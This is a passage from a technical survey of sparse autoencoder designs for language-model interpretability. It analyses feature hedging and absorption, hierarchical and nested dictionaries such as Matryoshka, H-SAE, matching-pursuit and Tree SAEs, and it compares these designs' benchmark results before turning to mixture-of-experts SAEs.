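In the parent and child example, the inputs $p$ ("starts with S") and $p+c$ ("short") are equally common. Suppose a prefix has one latent, whose unit direction has components $a$ along $p$ and $b$ along $c$. The best reconstruction of an input is its projection onto that direction, which leaves a squared error of $b^2$ on $p$ and $1-2ab$ on $p+c$.

| Direction $(a, b)$ | Error on $p$ | Error on $p+c$ | Average error |
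| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0), the parent | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0.851, 0.526) | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| (0.707, 0.707), parent and child merged | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The tilted direction, which mixes in the child, cuts the prefix's error by more than half. A small tilt always reduces the error, even when the child is rare, because the error it adds on $p$ grows with $b^2$ while the error it removes on $p+c$ grows with $2b$. If the child is present in a share $q$ of the parent's occurrences, the best angle $\theta$ between the latent and the parent satisfies $\tan 2\theta = 2q/(1-q)$. For $q = 0.2$, the latent's child component should be 0.24 times its parent component. Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on artificial data with that share and measured a ratio of about a quarter.

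The result also depended on how the two features were related. When they occurred independently, the latent matched the main feature exactly, although the decoder bias picked up some of the second. When the second feature was less likely to occur with the main one, the latent acquired a negative component of it. When it was more likely, the component was positive, but a strong enough sparsity penalty removed it, because the component made the latent also fire on inputs that contained only the second feature. The penalty didn't help with a parent and child, since a parent latent fires on the same inputs whether or not it includes a component of the child. SAEs with two latents recovered both correlated features correctly, so the one-latent SAEs failed because they were too narrow.

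Hedging therefore comes from reconstruction error, whereas absorption comes from sparsity pressure. Hedging gets worse as the dictionary narrows, while absorption gets worse as it widens. Hedging also shifts the directions of both the encoder and the decoder, but absorption changes only the parent latent's encoder. Correlation between features is enough to cause hedging, and nearly all features in a language model are probably correlated with some others.

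Absorption and hedging shift the parent latent's encoder in opposite directions. Absorption moves it from $p$ toward $p-c$, so the latent does not activate when the child is present. Hedging moves it toward $p+c$. A nested dictionary pushes the same latent in both directions, because the short prefix favours hedging, while the full dictionary has a separate latent for the child and favours absorption.

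The full dictionary limits the tilt even without sparsity pressure, because a tilted parent latent worsens the full dictionary's reconstruction of $p$. If the child is present in a tenth of the parent's occurrences, the prefix error alone is lowest when the latent's child component is 11% of its parent component. Adding the error of a full dictionary of two latents roughly halves that percentage. Sparsity pressure then reduces the encoder's tilt further, and can push the encoder past the correct direction into absorption.

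### How much do real dictionaries hedge?

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and colleagues used an indirect test. If a latent contains part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature gets its own latent. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B for 250 million tokens, added 64 latents, and trained for another 250 million. They also trained an unexpanded copy of each SAE on the same tokens. They then measured how much of the difference between the two versions' old decoder directions lay in the space of the new latents. They subtracted the same quantity for 64 random directions and called the result the hedging degree.

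Dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer hedged far more than wider ones, and the shortest prefix in Bussmann and colleagues' main experiment has only 2,048. The hedging degree was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest width tested, but a small positive value may not be hedging. Random directions are a lenient comparison because ordinary changes during training, like the new latents, tend to follow directions in which the activations vary a lot.

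In one case that is easier to interpret, the researchers added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192, and it came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of the new direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use. Links to other things also use "rel", so this looks like a parent latent losing part of a child's direction.

*Feature Hedging* (2025), an earlier post by the team, shows the fault in a nested dictionary. It reuses the artificial tree of 20 features from the original Matryoshka work, with prefixes of 3, 12 and 20 latents. The first three latents each represented one of the three parent features, but also included components of that parent's children.

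### Balancing hedging against absorption

The two faults have opposite effects on the encoder, so they can partly cancel. Chanin and colleagues therefore weight each prefix's error separately in the loss. Equal weights give the ordinary Matryoshka loss, and setting every weight to zero except the full dictionary's gives a plain SAE.

A test of this used artificial data with one parent and three children, each present in 15% of the parent's occurrences, and a short prefix containing one latent. With a weight of 0 on the short prefix, the children absorbed the parent. When the parent latent learned only from the short prefix, it hedged. A weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect result. Each run started from the correct dictionary, so the experiment shows where the loss pulls the latents but not whether ordinary training would find that dictionary.

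No single weight can suit children that occur at different frequencies. When the three children were present in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's occurrences, the best weight was about 0.17. At that weight, the parent latent still hedged slightly toward the most common child and was slightly absorbed by the rarest. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent, but have not tried it.

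The researchers trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B, using ten random seeds for every setting. Each dictionary had five prefixes, the shortest only 128 latents long, and each prefix's weight was a fixed multiple of the next longer prefix's weight. A multiple of about 0.75, which gives the shortest prefix a weight of 0.32, beat both the plain and the equally weighted SAEs on targeted probe perturbation (TPP), sparse probing and feature splitting, and still scored well on absorption. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) scores were better with heavier weights on the short prefixes. SCR and TPP are meant to measure much the same thing, and the researchers could not explain why their results differed.

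When Bussmann and colleagues had each group of latents learn only from its own prefix, absorption fell further but several other scores got worse. Hedging may explain this result, because blocking the influence of the longer prefixes also removes the pressure that counteracts hedging. For this reason, the Matryoshka SAEs that Chanin's team released for three Gemma models let gradients flow between all levels.

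### Snap loss

The post proposes a different fix, which is to measure error by the length of the error vector instead of its squared length. Under squared error, a small tilt adds almost no error on $p$. With the unsquared length, a small tilt of $\theta$ adds about $(1-q)\theta$ to the average error through $p$ and removes about $q\theta$ through $p+c$, so it increases the average error whenever $q$ is below one half. In this example, the parent direction is the best single latent when the child is present in less than about 41% of the parent's occurrences. Above that, the merged direction has the lower error.

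But this loss can also trap a latent at the merged direction. Squared error has a single minimum, often near the parent, so snap loss starts with squared error and switches to plain length partway through training. Snap loss removed hedging from the one-latent SAEs described above and from most of the nested dictionary trained on the 20-feature tree.

Snap loss failed when correlations were stronger. With 20 randomly correlated features and five latents, raising the correlated features' firing rate from 10% to 15% brought hedging back. Snap loss also failed when a parent feature never occurred without at least one of its 14 children. This may be common in language, since a word that starts with S is always some particular word.

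The *Feature Hedging* post found no visible difference between snap loss and squared error on any measure on Gemma 2 2B, using five seeds for each design. Chanin's team released SAEs trained with each loss for that model, and at layer 12 with an L0 of 40, both explain 72.6% of the variance. Hedging in real models may be too strong for snap loss to fix, or too weak to affect the scores.

### When does merging pay?

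Researchers also tried in 2026 to predict when a dictionary should give up separate latents. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, model a family such as fruit with a parent direction and several children. Each child is the parent direction plus its own perpendicular component of length $\alpha$, and $k$ children are present at once. A dictionary with a latent for every child makes no error but needs $k$ active latents. A dictionary with only the parent needs one, and leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. If each active latent costs $\lambda$, the parent-only dictionary is cheaper when

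$$\lambda \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 with two children present and 0.33 with four.

Zhang and colleagues call this outcome absorption, but it is nearly the reverse of the problem that "short" illustrates, because here the general latent survives and the specific ones disappear. They acknowledge that their theorem does not cover latents that fail to activate in some cases where they should. The theorem also gives no threshold when only one child is present, because the child's latent then incurs the same penalty as the parent's and makes no error. First letters are an example, since each token is only one word.

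For Matryoshka SAEs they predict a lower threshold, $\lambda = \alpha^2$. If the first latent already represents the parent, the only choice left is whether to include each child's component, which adds a penalty of $\lambda$ and reduces the error by $\alpha^2$. The argument depends on the shortest prefix learning the exact parent direction, which hedging makes doubtful. In their own model, the direction with the lowest error for a single latent is the average of all the children, which contains a little of each child's component. Zhang and colleagues say that the prediction needs an extra assumption here.

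The evidence for the theory is weaker than the headline results suggest:

- On artificial data the predicted threshold was within 6% of the observed one in all 30 settings. But that check computed the costs of the same two strategies that the formula compares, so it mostly confirms the algebra.
- TopK SAEs trained on artificial data switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, with families of 16 children, they kept the parent together with some child components.
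- The real-model test used public TopK SAEs on Pythia-160m, a small open model, and 50 families of nouns. Zhang and colleagues had committed in advance to a correlation of −0.6 or lower between the predicted threshold and how often one latent dominated a family. The result was +0.41.

They traced the failure to a bias from family size and developed another measure, which compares how well the dictionary's directions match the parent and the children. On held-out families, this measure correlated with the prediction at −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11. Random groups of words did not reproduce this. The dictionaries seem to reflect real families, but the measure differed between the two layers and was developed after the planned test had failed, so it does not strongly support the threshold.

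Zhang and colleagues also argue that hedging can't explain their results, because the latents' encoder and decoder directions match closely, with a median cosine similarity of 0.94. But we would expect a close match under hedging too, because hedging tilts both directions together.

Calculating which dictionary has the lowest loss may also be a poor guide to the one that training finds. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, ran an experiment specified in a research agenda on superposition. The experiment puts 256 artificial features into 64 dimensions and varies the share of features that form parent-child pairs, the L1 penalty and the dictionary width. When no features are nested, about eight are present at a time. For two nested features, theory shows that the best dictionary merges them. Plascencia trained 200 plain ReLU SAEs across ten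 of the 165 planned settings. None recovered all the features, and none contained a latent that met the definition of a merged pair.

The SAEs rebuilt the inputs almost perfectly, but most of the directions they learned matched none of the features. The typical feature's closest latent had a cosine similarity of 0.47 to 0.73, while a match required 0.95. Doubling the training time in one setting did not change the result. Plascencia then trained 3,300 SAEs across all 165 settings with a faster, more standard optimiser, and again found no full recovery and no merging. The share of nested features made little difference.

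This is a useful warning that low reconstruction error does not show that an SAE has found the right features. But it is weak evidence about absorption in ordinary SAEs, because these dictionaries were hardly sparse. If even tiny activations are counted, an average input activated at least 75 latents in each of the ten settings, more than the number of dimensions. Plascencia did not test TopK or Matryoshka SAEs.

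### Reducing absorption without nesting

If short prefixes cause hedging, it would be useful to prevent absorption without them. Two methods do this by using the overlap between an absorbing latent's decoder direction and its parent's. In the example, the merged direction $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with $p$, while $c$ alone has a similarity of 0.

*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) directly penalises overlap between latents. At each training step, it divides the latents at random into groups of 8,192, finds each latent's most similar neighbour within its group, and adds the average squared similarity to the loss. Comparing latents only within groups keeps the amount of computation proportional to the dictionary's width. Because the groups change at every step, similar latents eventually end up in the same group.

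Korznikov and colleagues trained OrtSAEs on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with ReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, each with 65,536 latents. At an L0 of 70, OrtSAE had 65% less absorption than the traditional designs. It explained about 2% more of the variance than the Matryoshka SAE and slightly less than BatchTopK. The three were about equally readable.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, also take into account when the latents fire. For each latent and its nearest neighbour, their penalty is

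$$\rho^2\,\big(\lVert z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert z_j \rVert_2\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the similarity of the two decoder directions (zero if negative) and $z_i$ lists latent $i$'s activations across the whole batch. Perpendicular latents pay nothing, and frequently active latents pay more for overlapping than rare ones do.

The bracket alone discourages absorption of a common parent by a rare child. Suppose the child occurs in a tenth of the parent's occurrences. The average L1 penalty per parent occurrence is 1.10 for the intact dictionary and 1.04 for the absorbing one, so L1 favours absorption. The sum of the two norms, divided by the square root of the number of parent occurrences, is 1.32 for the intact dictionary and 1.40 for the absorbing one, so this sum favours the intact dictionary.

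Jin and colleagues call this a theoretical guarantee, but it is conditional. The bracket rises with absorption only above a certain level of absorption, so it can limit absorption but not eliminate it. The condition held for 88.1% of the absorbing pairs they examined, and the exceptions were mostly mild cases.

They trained all four designs in the table themselves, on the same 500 million tokens at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. The first two columns of scores are averages over five runs. The fidelity score is 1 if the model's predictions are unchanged and 0 if they are as bad as when the activation is set to zero.

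| Design | Absorption (lower is better) | Fidelity | SCR | TPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.9621 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.9597 | 0.117 | 0.037 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.9615 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.9628 | 0.105 | 0.023 |

Matryoshka clearly has the best absorption score in this comparison by Jin and colleagues' own figures, although they write that C²R does. The difference between C²R and OrtSAE is within the run-to-run variation. Matryoshka also had the lowest absorption on Llama 3 8B, at layer 20 of Gemma, and after training on twice as much text. C²R had less absorption than Matryoshka only on Qwen3 8B, where even BatchTopK had almost none.

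Like loss recovered, the fidelity scores are measured against a zeroed baseline, which makes them look nearly identical. But the Matryoshka SAE's shortfall from full recovery was about 8% larger than C²R's, meaning it disturbed the model's predictions more. At layer 20 the two tied, and both did better than BatchTopK, so nesting does not always reduce fidelity.

The non-nested methods add less training time than nesting, which adds about 50%. OrtSAE adds less than 10% because it computes its penalty only every fifth step, and C²R adds slightly more. In a single run, adding C²R's penalty to OrtSAE lowered absorption from 0.061 to 0.052 without reducing fidelity.

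Neither team measured hedging, so we don't know whether these dictionaries avoid it. They have no narrow prefixes, but Chanin and colleagues' results suggest that even a dictionary of 65,536 latents may hedge a little. If two related features really point in similar directions inside the model, a penalty on overlap also pushes their latents apart and makes both less accurate. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C²R may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar.

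## Can a dictionary record which features are special cases of others?

A Matryoshka SAE sorts its latents from general to specific but doesn't record which are special cases of which. A latent in the second group might be a special case of any latent in the first, of several, or of none. Researchers who want a tree of these relationships have to work it out after training, usually by looking for latents that fire only when another latent fires. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 instead try to learn the tree along with the dictionary, or to change the encoder so that it handles hierarchical features better.

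### A small dictionary behind each parent

Earlier work by members of one of these teams suggested that a language model represents a category such as "dog" with one direction for the category itself and a small subspace in which each breed is a separate point. The vector for "corgi" is then the vector for "dog" plus a correction that picks out the breed. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, built this structure into a hierarchical SAE, or H-SAE. It is an ordinary TopK SAE with a tiny SAE attached to every latent. For each token:

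1. The main encoder scores all the parent latents and keeps the 32 largest.
2. For each active parent, a learned matrix compresses the activation to four numbers, or to eight in the larger version.
3. The parent's own SAE, which has 16 or 64 child latents, encodes those numbers and keeps only the strongest child.
4. A second matrix expands the child's contribution back to full size.
5. The program adds up the contributions of all the active parents and children.

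In symbols, with $V_j$ and $U_j$ for the compressing and expanding matrices of parent $j$,

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \big( z_j d_j + U_j\,\mathrm{SAE}_j(V_j x) \big)$$

A child's SAE runs only when its parent fires, so the child can't fire without the parent. This also means that nearly all the computation happens in the main encoder. The loss adds a tenth of the error that the parents make on their own, so that the parents have to represent something themselves and not just determine when their children can fire.

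The team trained H-SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, collected as the model processed Wikipedia articles in many languages. The H-SAEs reconstructed these activations better than plain TopK SAEs with the same number of top-level latents, and one with 64 children per parent matched a plain SAE that needed four times the computation. However, some improvement was to be expected because the comparison was not at equal L0. An H-SAE can use up to 64 directions per token (32 parents and one child of each), while the plain SAE uses 32.

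Absorption was lower than in the plain SAEs and grew more slowly with width. The gate accounts for part of this, because a child can't switch off its own parent, but it doesn't prevent absorption between two parents. For example, a top-level latent for "short" can still absorb "starts with S".

Muchane and colleagues also tested for duplicate latents in different languages, such as separate latents for French and English full stops. They translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token. English and French shared about 3.8 of the eight in the H-SAE and 3.1 in the plain SAE, and the other language pairs also shared more in the H-SAE.

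The evidence that the children are meaningful consists mostly of examples. One parent fires on marriage, including the Hindi word "shaadi", and has children for divorce and engagement. Another fires on question words and has children for "what", "where" and "who". These examples are convincing, but the team reported no readability scores because they consider automated scores misleading for abstract latents.

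Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) adapted the design in *Digging Deeper*. Their version, HiSAE, drops the compression step and can keep several children per parent. Each child could in principle have its own sub-dictionary, and so on to any depth, but they tested only two levels, and on image classifiers rather than language models. Starting from a classifier that had learned only broad concepts, HiSAE split each concept into narrower ones, such as "apple", then split those into still narrower ones, such as "red apple".

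On artificial kitchen scenes, a new classifier trained on these discovered concepts predicted the true ingredients with an average ROC-AUC of 0.80 and their variants with 0.79 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). These averages cover only successful matches, because they exclude every discovered concept that matched no known one at 0.7 or better, though most of the known variants had a match in every run.

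### Learning who belongs to whom

An H-SAE gives every parent the same number of children, however many special cases the category has. Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, let the parent-child links form during training. They train four JumpReLU SAEs side by side, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Every 5,000 steps, they match each latent to the one in the next smaller SAE with the most similar encoder direction, which becomes its parent unless the match is among the weakest 20%.

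Between these updates, an extra loss term pushes each parent's contribution toward the sum of its children's contributions:

$$\Big\lVert f_p d_p - \sum_{c} f_c d_c \Big\rVert_2^2$$

Training also replaces the parent with its children at random about 5% of the time. Because a child replaces its parent here, rather than adding a correction as in an H-SAE, the "corgi" latent must also contain "dog". This design uses feature splitting, which most others try to prevent.

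On Gemma 2 2B, a latent for science, technology and research had a child for scientific disciplines, which had its own child for the names of disciplines such as biology. Luo and colleagues found that their links scored better than links inferred afterwards between separately trained SAEs, both on how often parent and child fired together and on how a language model judged their meanings. The dictionaries also reconstructed as well as ordinary SAEs of the same sizes. But the two smallest are narrow enough that hedging probably affects the parents.

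### Encoding what is left over

The matching-pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) has no links at all, but its encoder is meant to suit hierarchies. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, based it on matching pursuit, a standard algorithm in sparse coding. An ordinary encoder scores every latent against the same activation at once. An MP-SAE picks them one at a time:

1. The residual starts as the activation minus a bias.
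2. The encoder takes the dot product of the residual with every decoder direction and picks the latent with the largest.
3. That dot product becomes the latent's activation value, and the encoder subtracts the latent's contribution from the residual.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat up to a set number of times.

If each direction has length one, the new residual is perpendicular to the direction just removed, so the next latent tends to represent something else. Costa and colleagues expect this to help because parent and child directions in language models seem to be roughly perpendicular, while siblings can overlap, a pattern they call conditional orthogonality. Extra steps never make the reconstruction worse, so a user can choose the number of active latents after training.

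On the artificial tree of 20 features from the Matryoshka work, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. The Matryoshka SAE kept parent and child features apart but gave siblings directions that pointed slightly away from each other. Only the MP-SAE recovered both the hierarchy and the siblings, though it too failed once the siblings overlapped heavily. On four image models, MP-SAEs explained more of the variance than the other designs at equal L0.

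On language models the results are much worse, and the parent and child example suggests why. Suppose the input is $p+c$ ("short") and the dictionary contains the parent $p$ ("starts with S") and the merged direction $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$. The dot products are 1 for the parent and 1.41 for the merged latent, so the encoder picks the merged latent. This leaves no residual, so the parent does not fire. A plain SAE has to learn the encoder direction $p-c$ to get this result, but in an MP-SAE it follows from the selection rule. The MP-SAE can then use the saved step to encode something else in the activation.

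The post *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* reports a test of MP-SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of about 32,000 latents and L0 of 85 and 265. The MP-SAEs reconstructed better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at both L0 values. But they had far more absorption than either, and they did worse on sparse probing across more than 140 datasets. Absorption is one way to improve reconstruction at a given L0, so the better reconstruction and the worse results on the other two measures may have the same cause.

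The MP-SAEs were also slow to train, because each step takes as much computation as a full pass through an ordinary encoder. Training took about 24 hours, compared with about two for an ordinary SAE, and could take more than 100 hours if the number of steps was not limited. A version with exactly 85 steps per token trained more than three times as fast and reconstructed its inputs slightly better. Surprisingly, no latents died, although the loss had no term to prevent this. The post recommends MP-SAEs for research on SAE design but not as a first choice for interpreting a model.

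### When is a link real?

Two features are usually treated as parent and child if the parent fires on nearly all the tokens where the child fires. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) call this activation coverage and show that it isn't enough to establish the relationship.

One problem is latents that fire very often. For example, a latent that fired on 20% of tokens had no apparent meaning, but it had perfect coverage of many specific latents, so by this test it was the parent of all of them.

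The test can also give wrong results for rarer latents. Another latent fires mainly on words about time, such as "today", "morning" and the days of the week. Coverage gave it three children. Two were narrower time latents, but the third fired on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent was weakly active on those words too, and coverage counts any activation above zero.

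Cao and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction condition. They train a linear probe to recognise the tokens on which the child fires, and treat the probe's direction $d_c^*$ as the true direction of the child's concept. The score for a pair is

$$S = \min\big(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p\big)$$

where $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the decoder directions of the child and the parent. A high score requires both latents to help build the child's concept. For "short", whose true direction is $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$, the pair $p$ and $c$ scores 0.71. An unrelated parent would score about 0, however often it fired. The time latent matched the probe for the political latent much less well than the probes for its two genuine children.

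The reconstruction condition isn't enough by itself either. A latent for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched the probe for "Monday" better than the time latent did. The coverage condition is needed to rule out the prefix latent as the parent, since a parent has to include all the child's cases.

### How the Tree SAE trains

A Tree SAE divides its latents into two or four tiers. Each latent's recorded parent is either a latent in any earlier tier or an imaginary root that is always active. If the parent is inactive, the encoder sets the child to zero, which guarantees coverage for every recorded link.

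The loss adds up the errors after the first tier, after the first two, and so on, as in a Matryoshka SAE. Cao and colleagues prove that this works against unrelated parents. Their argument considers one child concept, represented by a parent and child that always fire together and whose directions are nearly perpendicular. With exactly perpendicular directions and the best activation values, the errors are:

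| Parent's match with the concept | Child's match | Plain error | Cumulative error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plain loss is the same in all three cases, while the cumulative loss penalises the unrelated parent in the first row. But the cumulative loss is lowest in the last row, where the parent has become the child's concept. A parent with several children can't match all of them, so in practice it should settle somewhere in between. The same pull toward the children causes hedging in short prefixes.

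A fixed tree would leave many children attached to parents that rarely fire, where they get almost no training. The program therefore moves dead children every 3,000 to 10,000 steps. For each parent, it adds up the training loss on the tokens where that parent fires. It then assigns children one at a time, each to the parent that would have the most loss per child after receiving it. If two parents have losses of 12 and 5 and there are three children, the first parent gets two and the second gets one. Only children that haven't fired for 10 million tokens move. Halfway through training, the program attaches any that are still dead to the root, where they can fire on any token but no longer record a relationship.

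### The comparison on GPT-2 Small

Cao and colleagues trained Tree, Matryoshka, TopK and matching-pursuit SAEs at layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, each with 24,576 latents. L0 ranged from 32 to 80 for the first three types and was not preset for the matching-pursuit SAEs.

The Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as the Matryoshka SAEs, and both had less than the TopK SAEs. The Tree SAEs had slightly more composition than the Matryoshka SAEs, were about as readable, and reconstructed activations better than the Matryoshka or TopK SAEs. The MP-SAEs again had the best reconstruction, but they did worse than TopK on absorption and splitting, and their latents were the hardest to interpret. Two separate teams have therefore found the same weakness in matching pursuit, on different language models.

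To test the links, the team sampled 100 parents from each SAE and trained a probe for each of their supposed children. A link counted as correct if both the parent and the child ranked among the five latents whose directions best matched the probe. Tree SAEs had a much higher share of correct links than the other SAEs. The test partly measures what the Tree SAE was designed to do, since the reconstruction condition motivated its loss.

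The recorded links were only slightly more accurate than links found by searching the same Tree SAE for latents that fire together. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from how the latents were trained, and recording the tree adds a little. Some recorded links still fail the reconstruction condition.

The other weakness is dead latents. Cao and colleagues report that Tree SAEs have many more than other designs, and they attribute this to the strict gate. In a separate run that applied the usual dead-latent loss to every tier, reassignment reduced the share of dead latents almost to zero, while 8% of the third tier stayed dead without reassignment. The main runs applied that loss only to the first tier, which improved reconstruction but left more latents dead. For future work, they suggest a softer gate that would reduce a child's activation instead of setting it to zero.

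### Are the hierarchies meaningful?

Each of these teams judged its trees by its own standards. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, set out seven properties that a good hierarchy should have and measured them in six types of SAE:

| Property | Measure |
| --- | --- |
| A latent has one coherent meaning | Average similarity of the images that activate it |
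| A child is more specific than its parent | Share of links where the child scores higher on coherence |
| Siblings are related | Similarity between the siblings' top images |
| A child implies its parent | How often the parent fires when the child does |
| The parent is at least as strong | How often its value equals or exceeds the child's when both fire |
| The parent is often refined | How often at least one child fires when the parent does |
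| Their strengths rise together | Rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child |

All the data were images. The SAEs took as input the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and the image-patch activations inside Gemma 4 E2B, a small multimodal model from Google. The Tree SAE was not among the six. Only the H-SAE has built-in parent-child links. For the others, the researchers linked two latents when the parent fired in at least about 90% of the cases where the child fired, which is the coverage test that Cao and colleagues criticise. But they removed latents with huge numbers of children, which should exclude the worst false parents.

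There were two kinds of Matryoshka SAE. One nests dictionaries, as in Bussmann and colleagues' work. The other, from *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, nests levels of sparsity, so that the strongest 64 latents must rebuild the activation, then the strongest 128, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The results for CLIP were:

| Design | Variance unexplained | Latents in the hierarchy | Latents at the third level or deeper |
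| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0.110 | 2,120 | 80 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 0.107 | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 0.112 | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 0.115 | 6,137 | 0 |
| MP-SAE | 0.061 | 0 | 0 |

The sixth type, which penalises activity more in some groups of latents than in others, was no better than TopK.

The plain TopK SAE did surprisingly well. About a third of its latents fitted into a hierarchy, children were usually more specific than their parents, and siblings were related. But activation was inconsistent, since parents often fired without any of their children, and the activation strengths of parents and children matched poorly.

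Nested sparsity gave the only hierarchy with much depth. In one branch, chickens came under birds, and roosters, hens and eggs came under chickens. In another, a latent for "pool" covered both swimming pools and billiard tables, presumably because CLIP learned from captions. Some of the depth is repetition, however, since about 1,700 latents overlapped so much with a sibling that they may be near-duplicates.

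The H-SAE's children fired along with their parents, as the gate requires, but they were mostly less coherent than the parents. One parent fired on kitchens and living rooms, and its children had no clear connection to either. The marriage and airport examples from Muchane and colleagues were much better, but the settings were very different. The CLIP version had only 361 parents with 32 active at once, so an average parent fired on about 9% of images. A parent that fires so often may be too vague to have sensible special cases. In a text H-SAE with 16,000 parents, the figure is about 0.2%. The result therefore shows that a gate can't create a meaningful hierarchy by itself, but how good the children are on text remains open.

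The MP-SAE left half as much variance unexplained as most of the others but produced no hierarchy on CLIP. A looser method of finding links did produce one, but the parent fired in only 12% of the cases where the child did. This is consistent with the encoder repeatedly selecting merged latents instead of the parents.

### Soft absorption

In ordinary absorption, the parent feature doesn't fire when the child feature does. Grandien and colleagues also describe a soft form, in which the parent still fires, but more weakly as the child fires more strongly.

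Chanin and colleagues' equations for partial absorption allow a parent latent to weaken without switching off. Halfway to full absorption, at $\delta = 0.5$, the parent's encoder points along $p-0.5c$ and the child's decoder along $c+0.5p$. For an input $p+tc$, where $t$ is the strength of the child feature, the parent latent's value is $1-0.5t$, and the child latent supplies the missing $0.5t$ of the parent direction. Reconstruction is perfect, but the parent latent falls from 1 to 0.5 as $t$ rises from 0 to 1. A test that only checks whether the parent latent fired would miss this drop, which would mislead anyone who reads the latent's value as the strength of the concept or tries to steer the model by changing it.

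All the SAE types with a hierarchy showed signs of this. The correlation between parent and child strength was positive on average, but in every design it was negative for many families. The negative correlations are the best evidence, because a correlation near zero could mean only that the two features vary independently. A child can also reasonably be stronger than its parent. As Grandien and colleagues point out, an egg may be obvious in a picture where the chicken is not. Matryoshka SAEs of both kinds reduced ordinary absorption but still had the soft form.

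The researchers suspect that sparsity is the underlying cause and suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent activations might be more useful. The success of nested sparsity is consistent with this, because the method adds looser sparsity budgets to the usual one, unlike HierarchicalTopK, described earlier, which adds tighter ones.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) also provides some direct evidence from text, following the same parent and child in TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents. The parent fired in 41% of the cases where the child did at an L0 of 40, and in 91% at an L0 of 160. Latents fire more often at a higher L0, which raises coverage even between unrelated latents, so part of the increase may not reflect a hierarchy. But for this pair at least, whether the dictionary shows absorption or a proper hierarchy depends heavily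 on how many latents can be active at once.

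## Does splitting the dictionary among experts make it cheaper?

Adding children to an H-SAE takes little extra compute, but its main encoder still compares every activation with every parent latent, which accounts for most of the computation in a wide dictionary. Mixture-of-experts designs split the dictionary into smaller ones, called experts, and use only one or a few of them on each token. Many large language models split their MLPs the same way.

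### Why the encoder costs so much

The decoder adds up only the active latents. With 32 of them and an activation of 768 numbers, that takes 32 × 768 = 24,576 multiplications per token, however wide the dictionary is. The encoder has to compute every latent, because TopK compares all their values to find the largest. With 24,576 latents, that takes 768 × 24,576 multiplications per token, or about 18.9 million, which is 768 times as many as the decoder performs.

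A simple training step contains six equally large matrix multiplications, two to compute the reconstruction and four to compute gradients. Gao and colleagues found more efficient substitutes for five of them, mostly by skipping inactive latents, which in theory cuts compute by up to a factor of six. Only the encoder's forward pass stayed dense. In practice it took up much of the compute, and its output took up much of the memory. With a dictionary of 24,576 latents, a batch of 8,192 tokens produces 201 million latent values, more than five times the number of weights in the encoder and decoder combined.

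Once the decoder skips inactive latents, optimizing it further saves little on a single GPU. Balagansky and colleagues built the error calculation into the decoding step, which cut training time by about 5% and saved no memory. Decoder efficiency matters more across many GPUs, because they have to exchange their parts of the reconstruction. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports that sparse decoding made each training step 2.9 times faster on 128 GPUs for dictionaries spread over several layers.

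### One expert per token

The Switch SAE, which Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced, reduces the cost of the encoder itself. It consists of several TopK SAEs and a small router that chooses between them. For each token:

1. The router computes one score per expert and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.
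2. The program picks the most probable expert, $i^*$, and ignores the rest.
3. That expert encodes the activation, keeps its $k$ largest latents and decodes them.
4. The program multiplies the expert's output by the router's probability for that expert.

With $p_i(x)$ for the probabilities and a shared bias $b$, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = b + p_{i^*}(x)\, W^{dec}_{i^*}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(W^{enc}_{i^*}(x-b)\big)$$

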